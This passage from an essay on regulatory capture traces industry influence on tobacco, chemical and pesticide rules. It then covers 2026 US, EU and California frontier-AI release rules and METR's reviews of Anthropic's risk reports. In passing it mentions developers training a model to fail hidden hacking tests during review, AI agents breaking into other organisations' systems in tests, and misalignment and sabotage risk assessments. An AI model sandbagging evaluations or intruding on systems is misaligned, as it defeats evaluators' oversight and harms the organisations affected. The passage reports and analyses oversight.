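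A consultancy told British American Tobacco (BAT) to work through a front organisation and recruit other large companies. BAT approached the European Policy Centre, a respected Brussels think tank, which set up a Risk Assessment Forum on behalf of BAT and its allies. Companies including Bayer, Coca-Cola, Shell and Tesco joined the forum or took part in its events. When EU governments were renegotiating their treaty in 1996 and 1997, the think tank and Europe's main employers' federation asked them to make cost-benefit analysis legally binding.

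The resulting Treaty of Amsterdam included a protocol, put forward by Britain, under which the Commission should consult widely before proposing laws and keep any burden on businesses, citizens and governments minimal and proportionate to the goal. An internal BAT document called this "an important victory". BAT then helped organise a 1998 conference on risk and agreed to pay for it, and the British government officially backed the event.

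Officials seem not to have known who was behind the campaign. David Byrne, the EU's health commissioner from 1999 to 2004, told the researchers he would be "absolutely astonished" to learn that the think tank had advocated for the tobacco industry. But a 2001 paper that the think tank produced for a Commission study named Christopher Proctor as chair of the forum's steering group, and Proctor was by then BAT's head of science and regulation.

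The documents are unusually good evidence of intent, which Carpenter and Moss require and researchers can rarely show, but they are weaker evidence of effect. BAT's staff had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors, and the passages of the protocol that they celebrated don't mention cost-benefit analysis or risk assessment by name. Some of what BAT wanted might have happened anyway, because the employers' federation had supported cost-benefit analysis since at least 1995 and a corruption scandal in 1999 pushed the Commission to improve its consultations.

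The chemical industry later benefited from the EU's impact assessments. When the EU proposed requiring companies to supply safety data on their chemicals, the industry hired consultants to estimate the cost. One of them, Arthur D. Little, was already working for the German chemical industry when the Commission hired it for an official assessment. It used the same methods for both, and its estimate was 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative figure. The Commission had trouble finding an independent consultancy because so many had taken industry work. Smith and colleagues believe industry assessments helped delay and weaken the law, including its requirement to replace some of the most hazardous chemicals.

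Tobacco companies did less well. Winning the argument over procedure was not enough to stop the laws that BAT feared most. By 2010 the companies' complaints about inadequate assessments had apparently only delayed EU tobacco laws, and many European countries had banned smoking in indoor public places. The EU adopted a stricter tobacco directive in 2014. According to *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* (Peeters, Costa and colleagues, 2015), the companies had expected the EU's "Smart Regulation" programme to increase their influence over health policy, while a World Health Organization treaty aimed to reduce it.

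BAT also wanted officials to consult affected businesses very early. Companies can therefore campaign for consultation, even though it can also protect against their influence. Much depends on whether officials consult other groups just as early.

### Two sets of studies on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that the chemical company Monsanto introduced. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", but in 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was "not likely" to be.

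IARC and EPA disagreed partly because they asked different questions and considered different evidence. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while EPA was concerned with the doses people are likely to encounter. IARC considers only studies that the public can examine. EPA also considers companies' own safety studies, which they must submit to get a pesticide approved and which are mostly unpublished.

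In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared the tests for genetic damage that EPA and IARC listed in their reviews of glyphosate. He found that EPA had relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99 per cent of which were negative, while IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70 per cent of which were positive. EPA also looked mainly at pure glyphosate, whereas IARC gave more weight to tests of the products people spray, which contain other chemicals. Benbrook has worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, but both lists are public, so anyone can check his count.

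Neither set of studies is a fair sample. A company has reasons to run tests that it expects its product to pass, and academics find it easier to publish a positive result than a negative one. The EU's requirement that studies be notified in advance would help only with company tests that go unreported. Most national regulators have agreed with EPA on glyphosate. A 2018 study of more than 50,000 American pesticide applicators found no significant link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at the centre of the dispute.

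EPA consulted an independent panel on glyphosate in December 2016. Before the panel met, the pesticide makers' trade association, CropLife America, objected to including the epidemiologist Peter Infante, and EPA removed him. The remaining members disagreed with each other, and some thought EPA had not followed its own guidelines for judging cancer risk. A federal appeals court found the same fault in 2022 and threw out the human-health part of EPA's glyphosate decision. The panel did not change EPA's conclusion, but it put the main objection on the record years before the court ruled.

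A rule about which evidence counts can determine a decision before anyone weighs the evidence. If Arden's commission accepted only published studies, it would exclude Arden's own test logs, including any bad results. If it relied on what developers submit, it would never see the practice network.

### Who wrote the 2000 review

In 2000 three scientists from outside Monsanto, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a safety review of Roundup and glyphosate, which concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people at typical exposures. Lawsuits by people with cancer later made many of Monsanto's emails public. In one from 2015, a company scientist, William Heydens, suggested that Monsanto could write a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign, and recalled that it had handled the 2000 review that way. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review and said its staff had given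 only the kind of scientific support mentioned in the published acknowledgements.

The emails came out in 2017, but the journal did not retract the review until late 2025. The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, cited "serious ethical concerns" about the authors' independence and accountability, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). The retraction notice is more cautious than some headlines. Van den Berg wrote that the authors "may have received" undisclosed payment from Monsanto, and that it was unclear which parts the company's employees had written (Nestle, 2026).

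He also objected to the evidence. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against the pesticide industry, quotes his finding that the cancer conclusions rested only on unpublished Monsanto studies. The authors had left out other long-term studies available at the time.

In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (July 2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called for the journal to reinstate the review. The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer, since a ghostwritten paper can reach a correct conclusion.

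Hidden authorship can make a company's own opinion look like a second, independent one. Regulators already received Monsanto's studies directly from the company. The review offered them what appeared to be a separate judgement of existing experiments on cancer, and no new ones. If Monsanto's staff wrote that judgement, it added little to what the company had already told them. Naming the funder would have helped readers only partly, because a company can pay for a review without writing it. A journal or agency would also need to ask who drafted the text and who chose the studies.

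### Asking commenters who paid them

In September 2013 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked commenters on a proposed rule to disclose any funding that might be considered a conflict of interest, according to Scientific American. The proposal, *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2013), called for a tighter limit on silica, a dust from cutting stone and concrete that can cause lung disease and cancer. About 2.2 million American workers breathed it, and OSHA estimated that the rule could save 700 lives a year.

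Sixteen Republican senators objected to the request in a press release from the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health and labour policy. They asked what legal authority OSHA had for the request, whether the agency would publish the answers, and whether the White House budget office had approved it. They also worried that OSHA would use the answers to prejudge comments and that people would stop commenting.

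The legal questions were reasonable, since OSHA was trying something unusual. The worry about prejudging also has some support, because the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment marked down even rigorous trials when they saw a company's name. There is less reason to think the request would have kept many people from commenting, because, as the Society of Environmental Journalists pointed out, nothing seemed to prevent industry commenters from ignoring it.

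MapLight, which tracks money in politics, reported that the 16 senators had received $151,266 from the rule's opponents since late July 2013, 120 days before they wrote the letter. That is an average of about $9,500 each. Companies tend to donate to politicians who already agree with them, so the contributions do not show why the senators objected.

No one appears to have published how many commenters answered OSHA's disclosure request, what ties they revealed, or whether OSHA gave any study less weight as a result. Some funding was visible anyway because trade associations filed their consultants' reports under the associations' own names. The request would have revealed the most about experts and small groups whose backers were unknown, but they could also most easily leave it unanswered. OSHA could have given them a stronger reason to reply by declining to rely on a study until its author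 named the funder, though it would have needed firmer legal authority to do so.

OSHA issued the final rule in 2016 with the exposure limit it had proposed, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2017. Without a count of the answers to the disclosure request, nobody can tell whether the request contributed to that result.

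## How governments wrote frontier release rules in 2025 and 2026

OSHA published its silica proposal and let anyone argue with it, but the White House published neither a draft nor the final text of the rules it wrote in 2026 for reviewing frontier models before release. The European Union and California worked much more openly, and in 2024 an American agency asked the public about open weights before it drafted anything. Comparing these cases can show when companies entered each process and who else took part, but it cannot isolate the effect of openness, because the governments also differ in their laws and politics.

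### What interviews and news stories can measure

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about industry influence on AI policy in general. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but a majority worried that capture could leave the country with weak rules or none.

These answers are consistent, since a firm can shape the options without turning the outcome against the public. The experts would also have had trouble agreeing on whether capture had happened, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires a clear account of what was in the public interest, and the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The figure of 15 may be somewhat inflated, because the interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered most, and some might not have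 thought of agenda-setting on their own.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They used 25 articles to check the list and 75 Reuters stories to count how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and violations or disputed readings of existing law. Companies and officials most often justified themselves by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, complaining about red tape or appealing to the national interest.

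Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count also depends on what Reuters considered newsworthy. Reuters might run a dozen stories on a copyright lawsuit against an AI company and none on a quiet meeting about a test threshold. The study usefully catalogues public tactics and arguments, but it would miss most of what Arden did to its commission.

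Neither study tracks an individual rule from draft to final text. Executive Order 14409 can be partly compared with an earlier draft, because reporters and lobbyists learned what that draft contained.

### From 90 days to 30

President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21, 2026, but rejected it a few hours beforehand. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, writes that he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising reports by CBS News and Axios, writes that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called the president. The White House has not confirmed the calls.

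The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it more widely. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30, which is about four-fifths of the way from 90 to 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought the two versions were otherwise "practically the same document."

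The timing makes it likely that industry pressure shortened the review, though the accounts of the phone calls are second-hand and officials may have had their own doubts about 90 days. Cooksey notes that the companies had also complained about letting the government decide which models the order covers, but that provision stayed in the order.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full order as published in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The first was to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access,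 and help choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. The 30-day period ends when those partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer.

The government is better placed than Arden's commission to choose the test, because the NSA sets the danger threshold and Arden would have no right to supply the questions. But the order had already narrowed the subject to cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from making AI systems safe to protecting against security threats. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

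The order invites only developers, among those outside government, to help design the framework. Agencies may share their assessments with researchers, but researchers have no part in the drafting. This resembles the example of stacking the deck in which a law guaranteed developers an early hearing and mentioned no one else. The order's opening section also uses one of the arguments that Birhane and colleagues found most often in the news, stating that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump had campaigned against AI regulation, so the sentence is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

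### Restrictions before there were rules

After Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. Within weeks the administration was restricting individual models. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to partners officials had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think this process should be the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

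Critics on both the right and the left concluded that the system was no longer voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it de facto licensing, and so did the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

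These interventions are evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which officials do whatever the largest firms want. They also change the bargaining over the framework. In the setter model, a firm that wants a 20-day review can get one from officials who want 60 days, as long as the alternative is no review. But if the firm expects that refusing will lead to an export ban it dislikes as much as a 100-day review, officials can ask for 60 days and the firm will agree. Although the order forbids mandatory licensing, the threat of export controls may have given officials a much stronger default than the text suggests.

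But a threat that officials use at their own discretion is a poor substitute for a rule, because companies cannot tell in advance what will trigger it and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike. The nonprofit Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has a history of using regulation to make companies compete for favourable treatment. Firms competing this way may put more effort into pleasing officials than into proving that their models are safe.

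Outside experts also risked losing access to some of the government's evidence. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd asked about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had been told to stop publishing its results. Without those results, outsiders would have less to compare with a developer's account of its own model.

### A framework that only companies have seen

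OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 3, an official confirmed to reporters that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reports in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The next day, representatives of more than ten companies met officials at the White House to go over the text. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials told the companies they would not make the details public. Some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it is unclear how final the text was. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports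 that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the conversations.

The companies also learned that the government would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported the same exemption. The exemption may be the most important choice in the framework, since nobody can take back a model's weights after release. Officials might have had good reasons for it, since open models often lag behind the best closed ones and a voluntary American programme could not reach Chinese developers. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had also campaigned together against early restrictions on open models, and all three were at the meeting. Without the drafts, an outsider cannot tell whether the exemption was in the first version or was added after a company asked for it.

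The excluded companies may also have gained from the exemption, which complicates the claim that secrecy protects the largest developers. Stan (2026) presents the case for that claim in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reasoning that everyone else has to work without knowing the rules. A small company with a closed model would have the clearest complaint, because it might not learn that the framework covers its model until it approaches the government, whereas OpenAI could plan for the review months ahead.

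On September 9, a coalition of 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that sharing it only with the largest companies might "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The organisations also wanted Congress to see the framework while writing its own rules. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

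Protect Democracy requested the text of the AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued in September. In its court papers, Protect Democracy (2026) describes a framework finalised in secret under an authority the government had not disclosed. The government agreed that month to a narrower request but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

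In its refusal, dated October 30, the government withheld all 30 documents in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the documents, which total 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages to AI developers about which partners could have early access to a covered model. The government said it withheld these messages because it had derived the partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes.

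The developers probably supplied those lists. If so, the government chose early users from candidates the developers had selected. Officials might never have considered a hospital network or software maintainer that was not already a customer, however much it needed to find its security flaws first. Officials could have added other names, but the index does not show whether they did.

The government had still not published the framework by early November 2026, three months after completing it, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that were still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it restricts sharing models with foreign governments. Six companies had signed separate voluntary safety commitments at the end of September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'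 safety commitments* (Duball) describes these commitments as continuing a self-regulatory approach.

### The case for secrecy and speed

The government has a reasonable case for keeping parts of the system secret. If Arden knew the exact hacking tasks in the benchmark, it could train its model to fail them during the review. A list of trusted partners would show foreign spies which companies held an unreleased model. The government also told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the records contained confidential business information and internal legal advice.

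These reasons are strongest for the benchmark and the list of partners. They are weaker for the framework, because the developers who would gain most from gaming it have already read it. Officials could publish who decides whether a model is covered, how long each step takes and how a company can appeal, without revealing any test questions. The coalition accepted that some portions might need to stay secret, but the government answered that it could not release any part of the records separately. Outsiders cannot check this claim, though a judge could read the seven pages privately and decide whether it is true.

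Officials also had good reason to hurry. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by mid-June the government was restricting its successor. If officials had taken almost four years to write a proposal, as EPA did with toxic air pollution, nobody would still have been using the models it covered. By the time of the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had also confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

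American law exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and policy statements that do not bind anyone, from notice-and-comment requirements. A truly voluntary framework would probably need no comment period. But courts look at whether a policy binds in practice, and the interventions in June make it harder for the government to argue that the framework does not.

Sixty days would also have left time for some public comment. Officials could have published an outline in the first week, taken comments for two weeks and still had more than a month to finish. A security researcher could have used those two weeks to propose tests or object to the focus on cyberattacks. After August 1, outsiders could only write letters and sue to see the text.

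### How four other processes compare

The table compares the White House framework with four other attempts to write rules for frontier models.

| Process | Who wrote the text | Who saw drafts | What became public | How outsiders could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, 2026 | Federal agencies, with AI developers | Selected companies | The executive order, but not the framework | Letters and a lawsuit after it was finished |
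| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Independent experts | Everyone, for three drafts | All three drafts and the final code | Working groups and written comments |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | State legislators, using an expert report | Everyone | The draft and final report, and each version of the bill | Comments on the report, then legislative hearings |
| US open-weights consultation, 2024 | Agency staff | No public draft | The questions, comments and final report | Comments before drafting began |
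| Anthropic's bill, 2026 | Anthropic | People in Congress, until a leak | The leaked text | Public criticism after the leak |

### Independent chairs in Brussels

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting in four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society joined the process in September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and released the final code in July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

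The Commission also held separate workshops where developers met the chairs. Because the code is voluntary, the chairs needed to know what developers could do and would sign. The AI Act also treats the groups differently. Under it, the Commission may invite developers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society and independent experts "may support the process". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had privileged access and that other participants had much less chance to discuss the text.

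The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of optional risks, leaving four compulsory ones: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Because the drafts were published, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act could compare them, and they publicly objected to the change.

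Birhane and colleagues write that the code was weakened at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. This criticism fits the third draft better than the final code, which requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. But the four named risks are the only ones signatories must always treat as systemic, and a company can conclude that a risk to rights does not qualify. Companies had pressed for a narrower list, although some safety researchers also wanted the code to focus on the most severe dangers. The drafts show when the list shrank, but not whose argument the chairs accepted.

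The most important gap was that the chairs published no draft between March and the final code in July, so outsiders could not comment on the last four months of changes. Even so, a security researcher had three chances to propose something like the practice network, and could see each time whether the chairs had adopted it. The process would have been easier to judge if the chairs had published a short reason for each major change.

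Most large Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies. The Act's binding obligations gave the chairs some leverage that they would not have had with a purely voluntary code.

### California's experts and the law that followed

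In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harms before releasing their largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group.

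The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks and issued its final version in June. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Li, a member of the group, ran an AI start-up and had publicly criticised SB 1047, but readers could find this out and judge the published reasoning for themselves.

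State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, added many of these ideas to a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In the setter model, Wiener could make the proposal but needed Newsom's approval, and the veto had revealed a good deal about what Newsom would reject. Companies therefore influenced SB 53 partly through the defeat of SB 1047, before anyone had drafted the new bill. A comparison of the first and last versions of SB 53 would miss this influence, as well as a requirement for independent audits that legislators added in July 2025 and removed in September. Illinois adopted such a requirement for large developers in 2026.

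SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not let California block a release, and each developer chooses its own danger thresholds. Arden could therefore satisfy this part of the law by publishing its 200 questions and its 60 per cent line and then following them. A security researcher would at least know about the test and could criticise it publicly.

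An early dispute over compliance shows the weakness of this arrangement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. That may have been the original intention, but a company that writes, applies and interprets its own standard has a large advantage over its critics, even when the text is public.

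California's choices may also shape national law. According to 高, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, favoured getting California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws and then having Congress adopt the result as a national standard rather than start from scratch. This is an openly stated agenda-setting strategy. It could spread a well-tested law, but it would also carry any gap in California's version into the federal starting point.

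### Asking about open weights before drafting

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, studied open-weight models in 2024 under an order from President Biden. In February it published a list of questions about their benefits and risks and gave the public 30 days to answer. It received more than 300 comments from developers, universities, civil society groups and individuals. In July the NTIA published a report recommending that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

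This was one of the few cases in which the public could contribute as early as companies could. The agency had no draft to defend, so a commenter could still suggest a new option or measure. NTIA staff still wrote the questions, though, and much of the discussion concerned marginal risk, measured against closed models and existing technology. Academic researchers had argued for this comparison, and it also suited companies that wanted to release weights. The comparison is sensible for a single decision but less safe when officials apply it to one model after another.

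The NTIA's conclusion pleased open-weight developers, but that is weak evidence of capture. Many academics and civil society groups had also argued against restrictions, and the report gave its reasons and described evidence that might justify a different policy later. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the government had done much of the monitoring.

In August 2026 the White House reached a similar result when it exempted open-weight models from its voluntary tests. The NTIA's open process and the White House's closed one both favoured open weights, so these two cases don't support the idea that public comments lead to stricter rules. Anyone can check whether the NTIA's reasons still apply to the much more capable models of 2026, but people outside the White House meetings can't assess the exemption in the same way because the government has published no reasons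 for it.

### A developer's own bill

Developers can also write the first draft themselves. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Companies and campaign groups often suggest wording to legislators, and Congress can change or ignore it. But legislators would still have started from Anthropic's definitions and options, the same advantage that an official at another company gained by handing EPA a 300-page draft regulation.

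Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

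According to 高, Anthropic had in August supported mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. It had also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress replaced them with something as strong. The leaked bill included a power to block models, but its conditions would make that power hard to use. Officials would have to prove that a model posed an imminent danger, even though Anthropic understood the model far better than they did. If they lacked the evidence, the model would be released. A requirement to go to court can protect companies from arbitrary decisions like those of June 2026, so Anthropic had a fair reason to want one. Congress could keep that protection and still require the developer to show that its model is safe enough.

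After critics objected to the section on state laws, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the section. The leak worked like a short comment period, because people with different interests read the text and within days the company promised a change. Without the leak, they might not have seen the wording until a member of Congress introduced it as a bill.

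## Outside review of AI developers' safety claims

Evaluators of frontier models already work without a licence, and Anthropic's leaked bill would have let them continue to do so. For now, a developer usually decides which outsiders may examine an unreleased model, how much they see and sometimes what they may publish. A review's independence therefore depends on who chose and paid the reviewer, what access the reviewer had, who set the question and who controlled publication.

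### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the longest public record of this work. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it free access to their models. It is funded mainly by donations.

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it invites METR to review parts of these reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the draft both with and without redactions and agreed that the risk was very low.

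The review published in May 2026 was much harsher. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also published a second version of its review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company planned to change after the criticism.

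In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had probably been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the success of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also may not hold for the next model.

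METR comes closest to being an adversarial reviewer for frontier AI, but it reviewed Anthropic's case in the form Anthropic presented it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its misalignment argument into eight claims, one of which is that the company has considered enough threats. The report also lists a change to the company's own danger threshold for automated research. University reviewers for NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, also start from a company's submission, but NICE sets the scope of the review first.

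There was also no official to choose between METR and Anthropic. The August report covered models as they stood in mid-July, so reviews published in October and November came too late to affect Anthropic's earlier decisions about those models.

### What the redactions hid

In its most ambitious review, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

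Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable and not only commercial, since helping rivals move faster could add to the risk. But the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

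The evidence that remained public is compatible with very different conclusions. METR's main calculation from benchmark scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can check these calculations, but not METR's reasons for settling on a figure near two. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

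Readers can't assume the worst about what Anthropic withheld, because a company with real trade secrets always has an innocent reason to withhold information. That assumption worked for Arden's missing tenth test because Arden had no such reason to hide it. METR partly solved the problem by listing the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

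An outside reader with access to both the public and private versions of a report can also catch differences in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August report with the private one. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

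METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's own safety policy. The public wording was defensible, but it made Anthropic look further from that threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It cited the progress it expected from future models, not anything it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have hastened this statement, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to be candid about its risks.

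### Working inside the company

Anthropic could have vetoed the October misalignment review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that they made small edits after the company commented but did not change their conclusions. An unused veto can still make a reviewer more cautious, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The terms have since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish without the company's consent. Anthropic can still demand redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the November reviews, METR also had the right to disclose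 whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This right does little harm to a company whose secrets are genuine, and it stops the company from quietly deleting an unfavorable result.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it rents space in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Ties like these might require an accountant to step aside.

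The November assessment gives some support to these complaints. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies later.

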